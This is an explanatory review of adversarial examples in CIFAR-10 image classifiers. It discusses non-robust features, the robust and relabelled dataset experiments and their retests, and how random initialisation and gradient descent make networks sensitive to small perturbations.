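# Random initialisation and gradient descent as sources of non-robust features in CIFAR-10 image classifiers

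## Non-robust features and their three suspected sources

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "ship". Neural networks do this well on ordinary photographs, but they mislabel photographs that someone has deliberately altered, even when the change is too small for a person to notice. These mislabelled inputs are called adversarial examples. Researchers have studied them since at least 2013 without agreeing on their cause.

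Tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier, and one account traces this to the data. Photographs contain faint patterns, called non-robust features, that predict the label. A network learns them because they help, and an attacker can overwrite them with a tiny change. Other accounts trace the problem to training, either to the random numbers that serve as a network's first weights or to gradient descent, the procedure that then adjusts those weights. Several of these accounts can be true at once, which makes them hard to test against each other. Many of the experiments that try use CIFAR-10, a small collection of images.

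### CIFAR-10 and the size of an attack

CIFAR-10, built by Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, contains 60,000 colour images in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Networks learn from 50,000 of the images, and researchers measure accuracy on the other 10,000, a thousand from each class. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. An image therefore consists of 3,072 numbers, and one can treat it as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The numbers are usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

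A network turns the 3,072 numbers into ten scores and predicts the class with the highest score. It consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. Training changes only the weights, written collectively as θ. Networks have a great many weights for such a small dataset. For example, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained eight sizes of WideResNet, a common design, with between 6 million and 316 million weights.

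An attacker adds a small perturbation δ to an image x. Two limits on the size of δ are standard on CIFAR-10. Under the per-pixel limit, none of the image's 3,072 numbers may change by more than 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. Under the Euclidean limit, the length of δ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) may not exceed 0.5. The Euclidean limit is tighter in practice, since a perturbation that changes every number by the full 8/255 has length 1.74.

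To find a harmful δ, attackers use the same calculus that training uses. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the network's scores turn against the correct label y. Its gradient with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) sets out the two basic recipes. The fast gradient sign method takes one step,

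x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)),

which moves every pixel value by the full allowance ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α,

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ),

where Π pulls the image back inside the limit whenever a step has left it.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under the worst perturbation found within the limit. A search can miss a harmful perturbation, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one. Most researchers therefore report results against AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. The public leaderboard RobustBench collects these results.

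As of April 2026, the leaderboard listed a network with standard training at 94.78% accuracy on unaltered test images and 0.0% under attack at 8/255. Its top entry, from Bartoldson and colleagues, reached 73.71% under attack. Two papers outside the leaderboard report higher accuracy under attack. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% against AutoAttack at 8/255 and 86.06% at the Euclidean limit of 0.5. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026), a single-author preprint, claims the highest accuracy at 8/255, 76.4%.

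| Network | Unaltered images | Under attack (8/255) | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.78% | 0.0% | RobustBench |
| *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* | 87.14% | 44.04% | RobustBench |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
| Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% | Own, with AutoAttack |
| Wang | 91.9% | 76.4% | Own protocol |

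Wang's figure needs the most caution. The method replaces the last layer of Bartoldson and colleagues' network with one that compares distances to class averages, and this layer makes abrupt jumps that hamper gradient-based attacks. Wang designed a substitute attack to get round the jumps, so the result is only as reliable as that attack. In a recent case, MeanSparse, another add-on to the same network, scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to it cut the figure to 73.10%. *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, invites outside researchers to submit adapted attacks for this reason.

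The highest accuracy a classifier can realistically reach on attacked images is also below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network, and estimated from this small study that people agree with the original label about 90% of the time. In the remaining cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. Still, adversarial training accounts for most of the improvement from 0% to roughly 74%.

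### Standard and adversarial training

Standard training looks for weights that make the average loss on unaltered training images small. Adversarial training puts an attack inside that search:

minimise over θ: E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E denotes the average over images and labels. At each step the procedure attacks the current batch of images, using the network as it stands, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues used ten PGD steps of size 2/255, which makes a training iteration about nine times as expensive as an ordinary one. Their best network also learned from 300 million synthetic images.

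Robustness of this kind lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard's per-pixel track with standard networks of the same or a closely related design. The robust models averaged 87.49% on unaltered images, 7.59 points below the standard networks. The highest recorded accuracy for a standard network is 99.5%. If robust networks have to give up patterns that help with classification, they should be less accurate, but the gap could have other causes, such as a harder optimisation problem.

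Adversarial training normally starts from random weights and uses gradient descent, just as standard training does. So random initialisation and gradient descent do not on their own force a network's accuracy under attack to 0%. They could still be sources of non-robust features, because adversarial training penalises every harmful sensitivity it finds, whether the sensitivity came from the data, the starting weights or the updates.

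### What counts as a non-robust feature

The data account has a precise vocabulary, which Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, introduced. They work with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and the scheme extends to ten. A feature is any function f that takes an image and returns a number, shifted and rescaled so that over the data distribution it has mean zero and variance one. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

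E[ y · f(x) ] > 0.

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives an attacker who picks the worst allowed perturbation for each image:

E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. The attacker can cancel its correlation with the label or reverse it.

Suppose an image consists of two measurements instead of 3,072, and both classes are equally common. The broad measurement equals 0.25·y for 90% of images and −0.25·y for the rest. The faint measurement equals 0.01·y for 95% of images and −0.01·y for the rest. Dividing each measurement by its standard deviation gives two features with unit variance. The broad feature has a usefulness of 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.8 and the faint feature has a usefulness of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so the faint feature predicts the class better.

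If an attacker moves each measurement by 8/255, or 0.031, the broad feature shifts by 0.031/0.25 = 0.13, which leaves a robust usefulness of 0.67. The faint feature shifts by 0.031/0.01 = 3.14, and its robust usefulness is 0.9 − 3.14 = −2.24. A classifier that follows the faint measurement gets 95% of unaltered images right and 0% of attacked ones, while one that follows the broad measurement gets 90% right in both cases. The faint measurement is therefore the better choice if accuracy on unaltered images is the only goal. Ilyas and colleagues make the same point about standard training in general, since its loss rewards usefulness and contains no term for robustness.

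The subtraction in the example holds for every linear feature. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, writes such a feature as f(x) = a·x / s, where a is a list of weights and s is the standard deviation of a·x over the (centred) data, and derives

robust usefulness = usefulness − ε · ‖a‖\* / s.

‖a‖\* is the sum of the absolute weights under the per-pixel limit and the Euclidean length of the weight vector under the Euclidean limit. A linear feature is therefore fragile when its weights are large compared with how much the data vary along it. The subtracted term does not depend on the label.

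### Random starting weights and one step of gradient descent

Practitioners draw a network's initial weights at random because, if the weights were all equal, the neurons in a layer would compute the same thing and receive the same corrections. For a neuron with d inputs, the variance of each weight is usually about 1/d, multiplied by a constant that depends on the scheme. The neuron's sum is w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. If each weight has mean zero and variance 1/d, the variance of the sum is (x₁² + … + x_d²)/d, the average squared input, which does not grow with d. With weights of variance one, a neuron that reads all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image would produce sums about 55 times as large, and the excess would compound from layer to layer.

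Gradient descent then repeats one operation,

θ ← θ − η · ∇θL,

in which ∇θL lists how fast the loss rises with each weight and η is a small number called the learning rate. In practice each step uses the average gradient over a batch of images.

We can extend the example with a third measurement, blank, which is zero in every image. The classifier computes a single score, w·x, and predicts its sign. Suppose random initialisation sets the weights to 0.1 (broad), −0.4 (faint) and 0.6 (blank). An image with measurements 0.25, 0.01 and 0 and label +1 then has a score of 0.021. With the common logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·score)), one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes each weight by η · y · xᵢ / (1 + e^(y·score)). For η = 1, this change is about 0.495 times the measurement the weight multiplies, so the weights become 0.224, −0.395 and 0.6.

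Gradient descent moved the weight on the broad measurement 25 times as far as the weight on the faint one, although the faint measurement predicts the label better. In their definitions, Ilyas and colleagues compare features after rescaling them to equal variance, but gradient descent operates on the raw values. The training procedure, as well as the data, therefore affects which useful features a network comes to depend on.

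The weight on the blank measurement did not change, and it never will under this rule, because every correction to it is a multiple of zero.

### Sensitivity that carries no information about the label

The weight of 0.6 on the blank measurement does no harm on ordinary images, because that measurement is always zero for them. But an attacker can set the measurement to 0.031, which moves the score by 0.019, almost as much as the initial score of 0.021.

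An off-data direction is a direction in pixel space along which the training images vary little or not at all. A fine checkerboard pattern is one example in real photographs, which vary very little along it because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. A network can respond strongly to a change along such a direction because nothing in training corrected the response.

This kind of sensitivity is not a non-robust feature in the strict sense. The blank measurement isn't a feature at all, because one cannot rescale a constant to variance one. If it varied slightly at random, independently of the label, it would be a feature with zero usefulness. Another network couldn't learn anything about trucks or frogs from it in either case. An adversarial bug is an adversarial example that exploits such a peculiarity of one trained network and carries no pattern that predicts the label. Ilyas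 and colleagues grant in a footnote that their findings leave room for bugs, and cite examples that the researcher Preetum Nakkiran built to contain no non-robust features.

The formal definition does not distinguish the two. Goh showed this by blending a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. For example, a blend can combine 0.995 parts of the broad feature from the example above with 0.1 parts of a flickering measurement that has standard deviation 0.001 and no relation to the label. This blend has unit variance and a usefulness of 0.80, all from the broad feature. Its robust usefulness is about −2.5, and the flicker causes nearly all of the loss. The definition therefore counts the blend as a useful, non-robust feature, even though it contains no fragile pattern that predicts anything. Goh called this a flaw in the definition. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this criticism of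 their theory but argued that their experiments with relabelled images rule out blends as the explanation for their results.

Testing the fragile part by itself shows whether the network had learned a non-robust feature. If the pattern that an attack adds to an image helps to classify new, unaltered images, the network had learned such a feature; otherwise, it was merely sensitive to the attack.

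### Data, starting weights and updates

The first suspected source is patterns in the data. Only the data can supply the correlation with the label that a non-robust feature must have, because usefulness is defined on the data distribution. If these patterns are the main source, networks trained separately on CIFAR-10 should learn many of the same ones, and an adversarial example made for one network should often fool another, an effect known as transfer.

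The starting weights contain no information about labels, because they are drawn before the network sees an image. They can still make the network sensitive to input changes, especially in the off-data directions. That sensitivity should differ from one random draw to the next, and grow or shrink with the initialisation scale, the typical size of the starting weights.

The updates are harder to classify. Gradient descent computes them from images and labels, so they carry label information and may strengthen a faint pattern that really predicts the class. They may also add small components to a neuron's weights that the task does not require, or lead to a fragile solution instead of a robust one that fits the training images equally well, for instance through a bias towards wide margins between classes.

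Calling random initialisation or gradient descent a source of non-robust features can therefore mean two things. The procedure may lead a network to rely on fragile patterns in the data that it didn't need, or it may leave the network sensitive to input changes that carry no information about the class, and this sensitivity is then counted as a non-robust feature. The fall in accuracy from 94.78% to 0.0% doesn't show which is happening, because an attacker needs only one harmful direction per image, and either kind of sensitivity can provide it.

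## Evidence that the CIFAR-10 data contain non-robust features

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues tested for non-robust features with two altered versions of the CIFAR-10 training set. They trained networks on each version with the standard procedure and measured accuracy on the ordinary test images. One version, the robust dataset, keeps only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. The other, the relabelled dataset, consists of images with small adversarial perturbations, and their labels match only the perturbation and look wrong to a person. The evidence from the relabelled dataset has held up better in later tests than that from the robust dataset.

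### The robust dataset

An adversarially trained network presumably relies on robust features. Ilyas and colleagues used such a network as a filter:

1. Train a ResNet-50, a common design with 50 layers, adversarially on CIFAR-10 with the Euclidean limit of 0.5.
2. Take a training image x with label y and record g(x), the list of numbers that enters the network's last layer. The network computes its ten scores from this list alone, so the list represents every feature it uses.
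3. Pick another training image at random, whatever its label, and adjust its pixels by gradient descent until its own list comes close to g(x). In symbols, minimise ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ over images x′, in 1,000 steps.
4. Store the adjusted image with the label y.

The starting image is chosen at random, independently of the label y, so features that the adjustment leaves unchanged cannot predict y on average. Only the features that the adversarially trained network uses should still correlate with y. This assumes that the adjustment doesn't change the other features, and no one has a list of those features to check the assumption against.

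Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on the adjusted images in the standard way. As a control, they built a "non-robust dataset" by the same steps, but with a standard network instead of the adversarially trained one. They also tried starting step 3 from random noise instead of a random image. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary test set, with attacks under the Euclidean limit.

| Training | Unaltered images | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
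|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, robust dataset (from images) | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, robust dataset (from noise) | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Standard, non-robust dataset (from images) | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Standard, non-robust dataset (from noise) | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |

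Standard training on the robust dataset raised accuracy under the smaller attack from 4.49% to about 48%. The control network's accuracy stayed near zero, so reconstructing images does not by itself produce robustness. Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when they trained a network with a different architecture from the one used to make the dataset.

The new network is still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. Under the smaller attack, it correctly classified 77.33% of its own training images, 62.49% of new images that the same procedure built from the test set, and 48.27% of ordinary test images. About half of this drop is the usual gap between training images and new ones, and the rest arises because the reconstructed images differ from real photographs.

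In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published other researchers' comments on the work, along with a reply titled *Discussion and Author Responses*. In it, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued that the robust dataset refutes the claim that some aspect of standard training, such as stochastic gradient descent, the ResNet design or an excess of weights, makes a network vulnerable whatever the dataset. A network with all these aspects was partly robust when only the data changed.

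Random initialisation belongs on the same list, since the new network also started from random weights. But the network still misclassifies 78% of attacked test images at the limit of 0.5, and the experiment doesn't rule out the training procedure as a cause of this remaining vulnerability.

### Retests with stronger attacks

Ilyas and colleagues checked their figure with up to 2,500 PGD steps and with a second loss function, and accuracy levelled off at 48.27%. However, both checks rely on the network's gradients, so both fail if those gradients become uninformative.

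In *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022) built a robust dataset with a network adversarially trained under the per-pixel limit, then trained four smaller networks on it. Their apparent robustness to PGD mostly disappeared under AutoAttack, which includes an attack that needs no gradients. At 8/255, the four networks scored between 7.35% and 52.91% against PGD with 20 steps, but at most 0.40% against AutoAttack. Adversarial training of the same four designs gave 18.95% to 35.35% against AutoAttack, so the designs were capable of some robustness.

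This happens because these networks assign nearly all test images to a class with extreme confidence. On correctly classified images, the loss and its gradient shrink towards zero, so PGD has no useful direction to follow. Tsilivis and colleagues saw the same pattern with a training set optimised directly for robustness, without an adversarially trained network as a filter. A small convolutional network trained on that set scored 67.03% against PGD and 0.00% against AutoAttack.

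Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, objected that Tsilivis and colleagues had trained without data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly shifting, mirroring or otherwise altering training images. Ilyas and colleagues had used augmentation with their robust dataset. Li and colleagues found in their own experiments that the choice of augmentation makes a large difference, and that some robustness survives AutoAttack at smaller perturbation limits.

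Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2023), in *Not So Robust After All*, varied the type of attack instead. They reproduced the original result under the Euclidean limit but found less protection under the per-pixel limit. A network trained on the robust dataset scored 16.8% against PGD with a per-pixel limit of 0.025 (about 6.4/255), while the adversarially trained network used to build the dataset scored 54%.

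| Test of the robust dataset | Limit | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | Euclidean, 0.5 | 21.85% | – |
| Garaev and colleagues | Euclidean, 0.5 | 20.2% | – |
| Li and colleagues | Euclidean, 0.5 | – | 18.93% |
| Li and colleagues | Per-pixel, 4/255 | 14.35% | 12.37% |
| Garaev and colleagues | Per-pixel, 6.4/255 | 16.8% | – |
| Tsilivis and colleagues, four networks | Per-pixel, 8/255 | 7.35–52.91% | 0.00–0.40% |

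Garaev and colleagues also concluded that training on a robust dataset is a special case of adversarial training, because a statistical test found no significant difference between the two kinds of network (p = 0.42). That conclusion is weak because the test compared only twelve accuracies per network and could easily have missed a real difference. The network trained on the robust dataset was less accurate in eleven of the twelve comparisons.

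The robust dataset therefore gives a small amount of real robustness, at least with augmentation and at the smaller limits. Standard training on the original images gives essentially none, so Ilyas and colleagues' counterexample still shows that changing the data alone can make standard training produce less fragile classifiers. Their results no longer support the stronger claim, however, that removing the non-robust features removes most of the vulnerability. Either the filter lets many fragile patterns through, or standard training itself creates some of the fragility. Li and colleagues took their own results as a sign that the vulnerability may not come from the data alone.

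### The relabelled dataset

The other construction starts from a standard network and tests the perturbations directly:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the standard way.
2. For each training image x, choose a target class t.
3. Perturb x with 100 PGD steps, within the Euclidean limit of 0.5, so that the network classifies it as t. These steps lower the loss for the label t instead of raising the loss for the correct label.
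4. Store the perturbed image with the label t.

For example, a picture of a dog may now be labelled "frog". A person would still see a dog and call the label a mistake, since only the perturbation matches the label. Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on 50,000 such pictures, then tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

They chose the targets in two ways. With random targets, every class is equally likely whatever the image shows, so the visible content doesn't help predict the label. With deterministic targets, the target is always the next class in the list, so dogs are labelled as frogs, and trucks, the last class, are labelled as airplanes. The visible content then predicts the training label perfectly, but a network that learned from it would classify dogs in the test set as frogs and get almost every test image wrong.

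The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images. It includes results for Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad classes, and for a control in which an adversarially trained network made the perturbations.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Deterministic targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |
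| Random targets, adversarially trained source | 25.2% | – |
| Deterministic targets, adversarially trained source | 5.8% | – |

When a standard network made the perturbations, both random and deterministic targets led to accuracy well above the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10. Ilyas and colleagues also tested on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers had collected to resemble the original. Accuracy was 55% for random targets and 44% for deterministic targets, so the result doesn't depend on quirks of the original test images.

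In the deterministic case, if the new network had learned from visible content, its predictions on test images would match the shifted labels, with dogs classed as frogs, whereas learning from the perturbations would lead to correct labels. Only 16.2% of its predictions matched the shifted labels, while 43.7% matched the correct ones. When the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network, the figures were 65.5% and 5.8%. Perturbations within the size limit rarely change such a network's predictions, so they add little that points to the target class, and the new network learns from the visible content instead.

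These results count against the view that adversarial examples are only bugs. If the perturbations had exploited only peculiarities of the first network, a new network could have learned those peculiarities and fitted its training set, but they would not have helped it classify unaltered photographs. The same argument applies to the view that the first network had merely overfitted its 50,000 training images. Ilyas and colleagues note that perturbations Nakkiran designed as bugs did not help a new network classify unaltered photographs.

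The experiment does not measure how much of a typical perturbation carries information about the class. A perturbation could contain one part that generalises and another that only the first network responds to. A new network would learn both, and the part that does not generalise would do little harm to its accuracy on ordinary images.

### Robust feature leakage

A perturbation can also shift a robust feature slightly towards the target class, even though the attack is too weak to reverse that feature. When the targets are random, a new network may be able to learn from this slight shift, because the rest of the visible content is unrelated to the target label.

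The example with a broad and a faint measurement illustrates this. The broad measurement averages 0.2 in the direction of the correct label (0.25 × 0.8), and the faint one averages 0.009 (0.01 × 0.9). Suppose an attack pushes both towards the target by 0.031. The table shows how strongly each then points to the assigned label.

| Measurement | Random targets | Deterministic targets |
|---|---|---|
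| Broad (robust) | 0 + 0.031 = 0.031 | −0.2 + 0.031 = −0.169 |
| Faint (non-robust) | 0 + 0.031 = 0.031 | −0.009 + 0.031 = 0.022 |

With random targets, both the robust and the non-robust feature predict the assigned label, so a network could do well on ordinary images by learning the robust one. With deterministic targets, the robust feature still predicts the original class, and only the non-robust feature predicts the assigned label.

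In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured the effect on CIFAR-10. He trained a robust linear classifier and took its ten class scores as features. The scores are linear, so one can confirm that they are robust by calculating how far any perturbation of Euclidean length 0.25 can move them. He then trained a new linear classifier on each relabelled dataset, using only these features, and tested it on ordinary images. Accuracy was 23.5% with random targets and 6.81% with deterministic targets.

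Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which appears to be a mistake. Ilyas and colleagues report an accuracy of 87.9% for Restricted ImageNet, and 63.3% for CIFAR-10 with random targets. Robust features alone can therefore reach more than a third of the corrected total. Since guessing gives 10%, they account for at least 13.5 of the 53.3 percentage points above chance. Goh describes his figure as a weak lower bound, because the features of a deep robust network might leak more.

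The result for deterministic targets is below chance, as one would expect if the robust features still indicated the original classes and misled the classifier. Goh found no sign of leakage there and thought it plausible that non-robust features account for most of the 43.7%. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the deterministic dataset partly to address this concern. The best single figure for the usefulness of non-robust features in CIFAR-10 is therefore 43.7%, not 63.3%. It probably understates their usefulness, because the network had to learn them while stronger visible cues indicated the wrong class.

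### The same test on biomedical images

In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with random targets on five medical datasets, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and ultrasound images. They reduced the images to 32 by 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR-10 images, and limited the perturbations to 4/255 per pixel. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class.

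Networks trained on the relabelled images did better than chance on all five datasets. They reached 59.24% accuracy on the tissue slides, compared with 11% for guessing, and 81.62% on the chest X-rays, compared with 50% for guessing. Because Mouton and colleagues used only random targets, robust feature leakage may account for part of this accuracy.

They also trained networks adversarially, to reduce their use of non-robust features. Accuracy on unaltered tissue slides fell from 88.55% to 76.08%, but on slides with blur, noise and similar corruptions it rose from 24.89% to 45.78%. So the fragile patterns seem to help only when new images closely resemble the training images. As with the accuracy gap on CIFAR-10, the lower accuracy on unaltered slides could have other causes.

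### The role of the source network

Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to construct both datasets, so neither is a direct record of the patterns in CIFAR-10. The robust dataset contains what an adversarially trained network responds to, and the relabelled dataset contains what a standard network responds to.

A robust dataset reflects how well its source network learned robust features. *Inducing Data Amplification Using Auxiliary Datasets in Adversarial Training* (2022) describes robust datasets built from two adversarially trained networks, a baseline and one that had also learned from an auxiliary dataset. Standard training on the second network's dataset produced more accurate and more robust networks than standard training on the baseline's dataset.

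Eric Wallace, another commenter in *Distill*, suggested that the relabelled dataset works by distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate an earlier one from its outputs. He showed that networks can also learn from images that an earlier network simply mislabelled. For example, if a mediocre network labels any picture with a green background as a frog, a new network trained on its mistakes will also associate green with frogs, and will classify many real frogs correctly.

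Engstrom and colleagues agreed that something like this happens, but argued that it supports their case. The new network can't be copying weights, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures. It must be learning features, and these would not help with ordinary test images unless they predicted the class. This reply is convincing on the main point, because the source network had no influence on the test images or their labels, so a pattern that predicts those labels must be present in the data.

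How does a perturbation come to contain such a pattern? Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) take up this question in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, a paper on how perturbations can encode the training data. The simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes, where we can follow the mechanism in full. Each step of gradient descent on an image xᵢ adds a positive multiple of yᵢxᵢ to the weights. After training, the weights are therefore

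w = w₀ + Σ cᵢ yᵢ xᵢ,

where w₀ stands for the random starting weights and each cᵢ is zero or positive. The strongest perturbation of Euclidean length ε towards a target t = ±1 is

δ = ε · t · w / ‖w‖.

The perturbation is a scaled copy of the weights, which are a combination of all the training images, with images from one class added and those from the other subtracted. It therefore summarises the training set, though it may look like noise to a person.

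Now suppose a second classifier starts from zero weights and trains on n perturbed images with random targets tⱼ. Its first step points along

Σ tⱼ xⱼ + n · ε · w / ‖w‖.

The images in the first term have random signs and largely cancel, so the term's length grows only with the square root of n, while the perturbations in the second term all point the same way, so its length grows in proportion to n. With 50,000 images, ε = 0.5 and a typical image length of 14 (after subtracting the average image), the first term has a length of about 3,100 and the second a length of 25,000. The second classifier therefore moves mainly towards the first classifier's weights, even though each perturbation is tiny compared with the image it is added to.

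The calculation also shows why the relabelled dataset can't establish whether non-robust features come from the data or the starting weights. The copy includes w₀, so the second classifier inherits any part of w₀ that lies in off-data directions, along with the blend of training images. This hardly changes its accuracy on ordinary test images, because those images barely vary in these directions. A deep network is not linear, so the figures don't apply to the ResNet-50, but a mixture of learned patterns and leftover randomness would also pass Ilyas and colleagues' test there.

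In the same discussion, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer gave evidence that doesn't require perturbations from a trained network. They showed that models can learn to classify images from only the high-frequency component, the fine pixel-to-pixel detail that looks meaningless to people. Images therefore contain predictive patterns that people don't notice. These patterns aren't necessarily non-robust in the formal sense, but faint ones are likely to be.

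### Non-robust features under other learning objectives

Li and colleagues tested whether non-robust features help a network in self-supervised learning, where it trains on images without labels. They used three methods. In contrastive learning, the network learns to recognise altered copies of the same image. In masked image modelling, it fills in missing patches. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. For each method, they trained a network on a robust or non-robust version of CIFAR-10, fitted a linear classifier to the features it had learned, and measured accuracy on the ordinary test images.

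They then divided this accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reaches with the original images. The lowest ratio across the three methods and ordinary supervised learning was 0.791 for the robust dataset and 0.307 for the non-robust dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the corresponding ratios were 0.672 and 0.134. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning rather than "real" features.

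They also found that adversarial examples transfer well between architectures trained on labels, but poorly between supervised and self-supervised networks, even with the same architecture. This suggests that non-robust features are not simply the most informative patterns in the images, since one would expect every good learner to pick those up.

The results are weaker evidence against non-robust features in the data than the paper's title suggests. Ilyas and colleagues define a useful feature as one that correlates with the label, but self-supervised methods train without labels. In the non-robust dataset built from images, each picture mostly looks like the random image it was made from, and the label matches only a faint pattern added to that image. Filling in patches or removing noise depends mostly on the visible picture and little on the faint pattern, so the poor results of these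 methods don't show that the pattern fails to predict the class.

The experiments establish that a network won't necessarily learn a non-robust feature just because the data contain it. The learning objective also matters, so other parts of the training procedure may matter too, including the starting weights and the gradient descent updates.

### What the original authors do not claim

The title *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* suggests a stronger claim than its authors intended. In their *Distill* reply, Engstrom and colleagues listed two claims they had not meant to make.

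Ilyas et al. accept that adversarial examples can also be bugs, caused by overfitting to a limited number of images or by the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. They argue that fixing such bugs would not be enough to make a network robust, because a network with no bugs could still learn fragile patterns that predict the class.

The other is that adversarial examples are "purely a result of the dataset". A dataset may contain useful non-robust features that a given network never learns. As a possible example, they mention features that only certain architectures can pick up.

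## How random starting weights make an untrained network sensitive

An untrained network has learned nothing from CIFAR-10, so its sensitivity to input changes can only come from its design and its random weights. A small, well-chosen perturbation can change its output more than replacing the whole image with another, and this effect grows with the number of pixels.

### The effect of a small attack on the loss

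Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, derived this growth from the gradient of the loss. If an attacker changes the d pixel values of an image by δ₁, …, δ_d, the loss changes by approximately

g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d,

where gᵢ is the entry of ∇ₓL for pixel value i. This is a first-order approximation, which means that it ignores any change in the gradient along the way.

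Under the per-pixel limit, the fast gradient sign step maximises this sum by making every term equal to ε|gᵢ|, so the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Under the Euclidean limit, the best perturbation points along the gradient, and the loss rises by ε times the gradient's length. In both cases, the rise is ε times the dual norm of the gradient, the same norm as in Goh's formula for linear features.

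The approximation worked well in tests on CIFAR-10. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained small convolutional networks using several methods at many strengths, including adversarial training and direct penalties on the gradient. They measured each network's vulnerability, the share of images whose predicted class an attack can change. Networks with the same average gradient were about equally vulnerable, whatever the training method. However, the attacks changed pixel values by at most 0.5% of the brightness range, and the gradient may predict vulnerability less well at the standard limit of 8/255, which is about six times as large.

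### One neuron with many inputs

The simplest network is a single neuron with output w·x. Suppose each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/d. The average absolute weight is then √(2/(πd)), and the d absolute weights add up to about √(2d/π). The worst perturbation within the per-pixel limit therefore moves the output by

ε · √(2d/π).

For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, this is 1.39. A perturbation of the same size with random signs moves the output by only about 0.03, because its contributions mostly cancel. These figures, and those for single neurons below, are calculated for an idealised neuron, not measured.

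Without a perturbation, the neuron's output has a typical size of ‖x‖/√d, which is about 0.25 for an image of typical length 14. The worst perturbation changes the output by more than five times that amount, so it can flip the output's sign for almost any image, while a perturbation with random signs rarely can.

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528 and the worst case rises to about 9.7. The effect of random signs stays at 0.03, and the ordinary output stays about the same. The worst case rises because the number of terms grows as d while the typical weight shrinks only as 1/√d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that an earlier argument by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues predicted growth in proportion to d because it didn't account for the shrinking weights.

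Weights that shrank as 1/d would remove the growth, but they would also make the ordinary signal fade from layer to layer, so a deep network could not train.

The square-root rule assumes that the allowed change per pixel stays the same as images get larger. The rule doesn't apply under a fixed Euclidean limit, because the weight vector has a length of about 1 for any d. A perturbation of length 0.5 therefore moves the output by about 0.5. That is twice the typical output on CIFAR-10, enough to flip the sign in about 95% of random draws.

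### From one neuron to a deep network

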